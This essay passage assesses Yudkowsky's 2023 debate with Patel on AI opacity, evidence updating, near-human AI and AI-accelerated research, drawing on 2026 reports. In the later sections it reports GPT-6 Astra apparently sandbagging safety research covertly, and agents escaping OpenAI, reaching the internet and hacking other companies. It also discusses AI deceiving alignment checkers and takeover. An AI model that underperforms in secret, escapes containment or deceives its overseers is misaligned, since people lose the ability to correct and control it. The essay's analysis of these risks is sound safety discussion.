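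Stacking more layers mostly enlarges the part of an AI that nobody wrote. Yudkowsky thinks people need to know a powerful AI's goals before they rely on it, because a clever one would behave well while it was weak, whatever its goals. So he thought it would be bad if the first method to succeed was one that works without anyone understanding the result. He also expected that if stacking layers could work at all, it would work first, because people are such poor programmers that anything harder would take them longer.

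He told Patel that people understood AlphaZero's goals much better than they understand a language model's. AlphaZero's designers had written down what counted as winning, and it only played board games. A language model is trained to predict text, and we can infer little from that about what the finished model wants, if it wants anything.

Patel asked about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. Yudkowsky moved his hand slowly to show its progress and very fast to show that of capabilities. Patel pointed out that people had put far more effort into training GPT-4 than into understanding it, so more effort might close the gap. Yudkowsky suggested offering $100 billion in prizes, because good results in this field can be verified. But he said researchers were still working on models smaller than GPT-2, and he worried that anyone who understood GPT-4 would also know how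 to rebuild it much smaller.

By then Yudkowsky had set a test for the field in *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency*, a question on the prediction market Manifold. To pass, someone must find, inside a language model, a useful pattern whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Finding where a model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France doesn't count, since programmers could already represent such facts in 2006. Yudkowsky wants to learn how models do what older programs couldn't, such as talk like a person. At one point traders gave this a 26% chance. Yudkowsky will judge the answer himself, which is a weakness, but he set the terms more than three years before the deadline.

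His premise about opacity has held up fairly well. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "AI is grown, more than designed" when the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. He also said that the process often surprises developers and that its results are harder to interpret, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*.

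### The witch trial

Patel suspected that Yudkowsky would have found any outcome grim. He compared this to a witch trial in which a woman is found guilty if boiling water burns her, and also if it doesn't, because she must have used her powers. He asked what kind of world would have made Yudkowsky more optimistic.

Patel guessed correctly that Yudkowsky had written about this himself. In his 2007 essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Yudkowsky described Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of many accused witches. Accusers took it as proof of guilt if a woman fled, but if she stayed, they said the devil had stopped her from leaving. Spee could see the trick because he saw many cases, while someone who followed a single case would hear only one of the arguments.

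Yudkowsky answered that he would have been more hopeful if people had built far more powerful versions of the readable programs of 2001. This answers Patel's question, but it's easy to name a hopeful outcome once it can no longer happen.

The rule in Yudkowsky's essay, which he also followed when he raised his expectations of GPT-5 in advance, gives us a better check. What you believe now should equal the average of what you might believe later, weighted by how likely each result is. If *H* is the claim and *E* is the evidence,

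P(*H*) = P(*E*) × P(*H* | *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*H* | not *E*).

Suppose that in 2019 somebody is 0.90 sure that AI will end in disaster. They see a 0.30 chance that networks will keep improving as they get bigger, and they would go up to 0.95 if that happened. We can work out what they must believe if it doesn't happen, *x*:

0.90 = 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × *x*

*x* = 0.615 / 0.70 ≈ 0.88.

So they have to be ready to worry a little less if networks stall. Someone who would go up to 0.95 whether networks succeed or stall should have been at 0.95 from the start. The rise after success is bigger than the fall after a stall because success was less likely. A LessWrong reference entry, also called *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, makes the general point that a small chance of strong evidence one way must balance a large chance of weak evidence the other way.

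There is some evidence that Yudkowsky would have welcomed a stall. A few weeks before GPT-4 came out, he told Bankless that he hoped the technology would level off. He also objected to opaque AI systems before they succeeded. In 2008, when he had no idea which kind of AI would win, he wrote that it is bad not to know how your AI works.

It is harder to justify the size of his reaction. Say that in 2019 he was 0.90 sure of disaster, gave powerful, readable AI a 5% chance, and would have dropped to 0.50 if it arrived. Learning that it won't arrive should raise his belief only to

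(0.90 − 0.05 × 0.50) / 0.95 ≈ 0.92.

That isn't a lot more grim. To justify a bigger change, Yudkowsky must once have given readable AI a decent chance. This fits his old picture of a carefully designed architecture, but it also strengthens Cannell's complaint that no other kind of AI ever had a chance of working. If Cannell is right, Yudkowsky should never have had the hope he lost, so his earlier estimate was too optimistic by his own standards.

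Yudkowsky was also so pessimistic that good news could hardly change his estimate. Patel asked whether training on human text gave people better odds than breeding AIs in a ruthless contest for survival. Yudkowsky agreed that it did, perhaps by a factor of ten, but called this "0% instead of 0%." Someone who starts with a 0.99 probability of disaster, and the same 0.30 chance that networks scale, can't end up below about 0.986 if they stall, even if scaling would have made them certain of disaster. This doesn't break the rule, but to a listener like Patel it will sound as if nothing could count as good news.

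The same test applies to optimists. Someone who gave disaster a 10% chance might lower that to 7% because language models turned out to understand people so well. If they had given this success a 30% chance beforehand, a stall should have raised their estimate of disaster to about 11%. But many people would surely have taken a stall as a sign that the fears were overblown. Someone who would have found either result reassuring has made the same mistake as the witch's accusers, in the opposite direction.

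They may have a defence, because the two results could bear on different claims. A stall makes disaster less likely in the next ten years, while a model that understands people may make disaster less likely whenever powerful AI arrives, even if it arrives sooner. They need to say which of these claims they mean before anyone counts the evidence. Yudkowsky's argument about opacity is mostly about the second claim.

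The rule also explains why Yudkowsky told Patel that he was trying not to keep "predictably updating in the same direction every time like an idiot". A person can be unlucky once or twice. But suppose somebody gives each of four advances a 30% chance, and all four happen. If the four are independent, the chance of that is

0.30⁴ ≈ 0.8%,

so it's much more likely that 30% was too low. The same applies to how grim he felt. If he could foresee that each new model would make him more pessimistic, he should have been that pessimistic already.

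### Does time near human level help?

Yudkowsky conceded to Patel that AI had stayed near human level for longer than he had pictured. One listener suggested that Yudkowsky had expected a mind to be useless until it had every part of some core of intelligence, but that GPT-4 was useful with parts missing. The listener wasn't sure of this, but it fits what Yudkowsky said about expecting a final discovery.

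Patel thought the concession should make Yudkowsky more hopeful, because it gives people more time and they might use systems at roughly human level to help align the next ones. Yudkowsky shrugged when Patel asked how long this stage would last, and later insisted that the shrug didn't mean it would last a while. He said an AI that got better than any human at programming might leave the stage quickly, while one that was no better than humans at building AI might stay there until the next giant training run.

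He called alignment research the "nightmare application" for such systems. To do it, an AI has to understand how AIs work, how people think, computer security, and how an AI might get out of control. These are the subjects people would least want an untrustworthy AI to be good at. He would rather have it look for ways to make adults smarter, since it would need to understand only biology, though he thought even this would probably kill us.

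Patel argued that it's usually easier to check an answer than to find one. Yudkowsky agreed that this is true of proteins, because a laboratory can check an AI's prediction of a protein's shape. But he said people can test an AI's scheme for aligning a superintelligence only on systems too weak to kill them, so the scheme may pass every test and then fail on a stronger system. He added that people had argued for ten years about whether to believe him or Christiano, even though both of them were honest and human.

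Patel said judging would be easier if each man had a concrete proposal, with code. Yudkowsky thought judging the proposals would still be much harder than finding security flaws in an operating system, because the code wouldn't show what happens as the AI gets dangerously smart. Patel then suggested asking the AI for a mathematical proof. Yudkowsky said anyone who could state the theorem would already have done 99.99% of the work.

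Patel doubted that an AI only slightly smarter than people could deceive them so well. Yudkowsky gave himself as an example. He said he had invented logical decision theory, an account of rational choice, and that a hostile person could have used it against others in a way that people who knew the academic literature would not have expected. He didn't claim to be much smarter than the academics who had missed it.

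Some LessWrong readers weren't persuaded. One imagined answering the Wright brothers' question about wings with only half the explanation, because half was enough to please them. This reader argued that the brothers would still be better off, and that their experiments would show them something was missing. Another thought it contradictory to say that humans could solve alignment but couldn't check a solution. Someone replied that human researchers presumably don't have to worry about colleagues deceiving them, and that with enough time the researchers could do without an AI's suggestions.

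Yudkowsky seems right that nobody should trust a complete alignment scheme just because an AI proposes it, but Patel's case doesn't require one. AI could do smaller jobs whose results people can check, and Yudkowsky had told Patel minutes earlier that interpretability is work of this kind. The lack of interpretability had made him more pessimistic, and a long period with AI near human level would help with that if AI can speed up the work. He could still answer that capabilities will advance faster, which is something people can measure.

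In February 2023 Yudkowsky told Bankless that disaster would come too fast for anyone to see it. By the same rule, if a short stage near human level was bad news, a long one has to be at least slightly good news. He didn't say so in the Patel interview, although in the argument over values he seems to have accepted that models' reliance on readable English made success slightly more likely.

### Strong at some things, weak at others

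The mixture of strengths and weaknesses that Yudkowsky found surprising was still there in December 2026, more than three and a half years after GPT-4 came out. Go programs, by comparison, had crossed the human range in about two years.

The strengths had become much greater. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A week later, in *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to be very intelligent but a step back in "many forms of usefulness", and he kept mostly using an older Claude. That is one user's opinion, but people had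 expressed similar frustrations about GPT-4.

A system that can prove the Riemann Hypothesis is well above human level in mathematics. It counts as near-human overall only because it still does other things badly, and on this definition the near-human stage could last until the last of those weaknesses disappears. So the length of the stage doesn't tell us how powerful AI will become before the stage ends. Yudkowsky made a related point when he told Patel that AI would be "somewhere around human" but not like a human.

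The pattern of strengths is more informative. On the day GPT-6 Astra was released, Gary Marcus, the deep-learning critic who debated Yudkowsky in 2023, wrote that he suspected it would do best where someone can verify the answers and have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Few things are easier to verify than mathematics in Lean. If Marcus is right, AI has advanced faster on the kind of problem Yudkowsky grouped with proteins than on the kind he grouped with alignment.

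Alignment research provides a more worrying sign. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, reported that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, apparently covertly. If the model can do this work but is quietly doing it badly, that is close to what Yudkowsky warned Patel about. If it can't do the work well, safety research is just another task it is weak at. In 2020, Yudkowsky offered OpenAI $1,000 to settle a similar question, whether GPT-3 was unable to handle a string of brackets or was holding back.

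### GPT-6 and the end of the world

Yudkowsky told Patel he was no longer willing to say that GPT-6 wouldn't end the world, which some listeners probably took as a prediction that it would. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and it has not ended the world.

This counts against him only a little. If he had given a 5% chance that GPT-6 would end the world, its harmless arrival would favour someone who gave no chance by only 20 to 19. He gave no figure, and he was explaining that he no longer trusted his own sense of where the technology would stop. GPT-6 Astra's results support him on that point. ARC Prize, which runs a test of unfamiliar puzzle games, found that the model beat human performance on 96% of the levels. Someone who kept expecting progress from stacking layers to level off around GPT-4 would have predicted badly, though some of the improvement came from newer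 training methods.

GPT-6 Astra also bears on whether general intelligence arrives with a clear jump. In 2023 Yudkowsky found the boundary very blurred and suggested that even GPT-5 might be a more obvious case. Two models after GPT-4, the boundary was not much clearer. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called Astra artificial general intelligence, but he had already said in March that AI had reached that point. Marcus replied that success on ARC Prize's games isn't proof of general intelligence, and complained that scientists still knew little about how the system works.

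### AI speeding up AI research

Yudkowsky told Patel that foom would definitely begin once AIs were better than people at building AI, though it might begin earlier. By late 2026 there was evidence that AI was helping to build AI, with people still in charge. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that since October 2025 the company's models had improved on a set of benchmarks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8.

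METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the speed-up. It estimated that AI accounted for around 80% of it, though with a lot of uncertainty. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that the benchmarks may exaggerate the improvement because they cover tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In quick, informal polls, employees said that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR gave these polls very little weight.

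Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative about risk, saying that it could help other developers. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR on publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

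A doubled rate looks more like Christiano's gradual takeoff than a foom of weeks or hours. He had given a 10% chance that stacked layers would be clearly on course for slow self-improvement within five years. METR published its report almost exactly five years later, so even someone who held the gradual view might have been surprised by how soon this came.

But progress that starts gradually may still speed up sharply. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She also thought that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is roughly progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI has automated research. METR saw no important bottleneck that would stop progress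 over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in this.

Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz changed his mind very little, because he had already made the big changes. He told people who were making big changes now that this was probably wise, but that their earlier estimates must have been mistaken. Yudkowsky had drawn much the same lesson from GPT-4.

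### What Yudkowsky and Soares said in 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares published a book about the danger, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. A year later, they and Duncan Sabien reviewed the year in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), focusing mostly on what AI agents had done. They wrote that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, got onto the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. They also cited Patel, who had argued the hopeful side in 2023, for his description of secret AI "civilizations" that formed, died out and started again over the summer.

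These events fit Yudkowsky's remark to Patel that AI would stay near human level for a while and strange things would happen. They also fit his claim that smarter models fail in new ways, his reply when Patel suggested that the methods used to align GPT-3 would carry over to its successors. But the agents didn't take over, and people learned about the failures and could study them, as Patel had hoped a long middle period would allow. According to the review, though, OpenAI didn't admit what had happened until the end of July, and the public didn't learn how bad it was until August.

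In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares wrote that everyone on Earth will most likely die if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with "anything remotely like the current techniques", so his warning now covers the method as well as the result. This agrees with Yudkowsky's view that the opacity of these techniques makes things worse. Because the warning is about smarter-than-human AI, GPT-6 Astra's harmless release doesn't test it unless Astra already counts as smarter than people.

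*Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares thought humanity more likely than not had less than ten years left. He stopped contributing to his 401(k), an American retirement account, around 2016, years before GPT-3. He was evidently very worried before language models did anything impressive, and it's unclear how much more worried their success has made him.

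### What would settle it

The disagreement about speed should be the easier one to settle. Yudkowsky told Patel that foom would definitely begin once AIs were clearly better than people at building AI. He was right about a fast takeoff if AIs go from that point to far beyond human ability in a few weeks, and wrong if progress continues for several years at only a few times its old pace. METR's findings don't settle the question, because people at Anthropic still direct the research and mostly use AI as an assistant.

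To answer the argument about opacity, researchers would have to explain how a leading model does something that no older program could do, then use the explanation to predict how the model will behave in a new situation. A "yes" on Yudkowsky's Manifold question would require less. It should make him a little less grim, and by the rule in his essay, a "no" should make him slightly more grim.

Before anything very dangerous exists, people can also test whether near-human AI helps with alignment. One group could have an AI write safety proposals, some sound and others with a serious flaw that the AI has tried to hide. A second group, with AI help of its own, would try to identify the flawed ones. If the second group kept succeeding as the AIs got better, Patel's case would be much stronger. If it began to fail while the AIs were only slightly better than people, Yudkowsky would have good evidence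 that checking alignment work isn't easier than doing it.

Even a long run of successes wouldn't show what a superintelligence would do with real power. People could find that out only by building one that could take over and seeing whether it does, and Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to try this.
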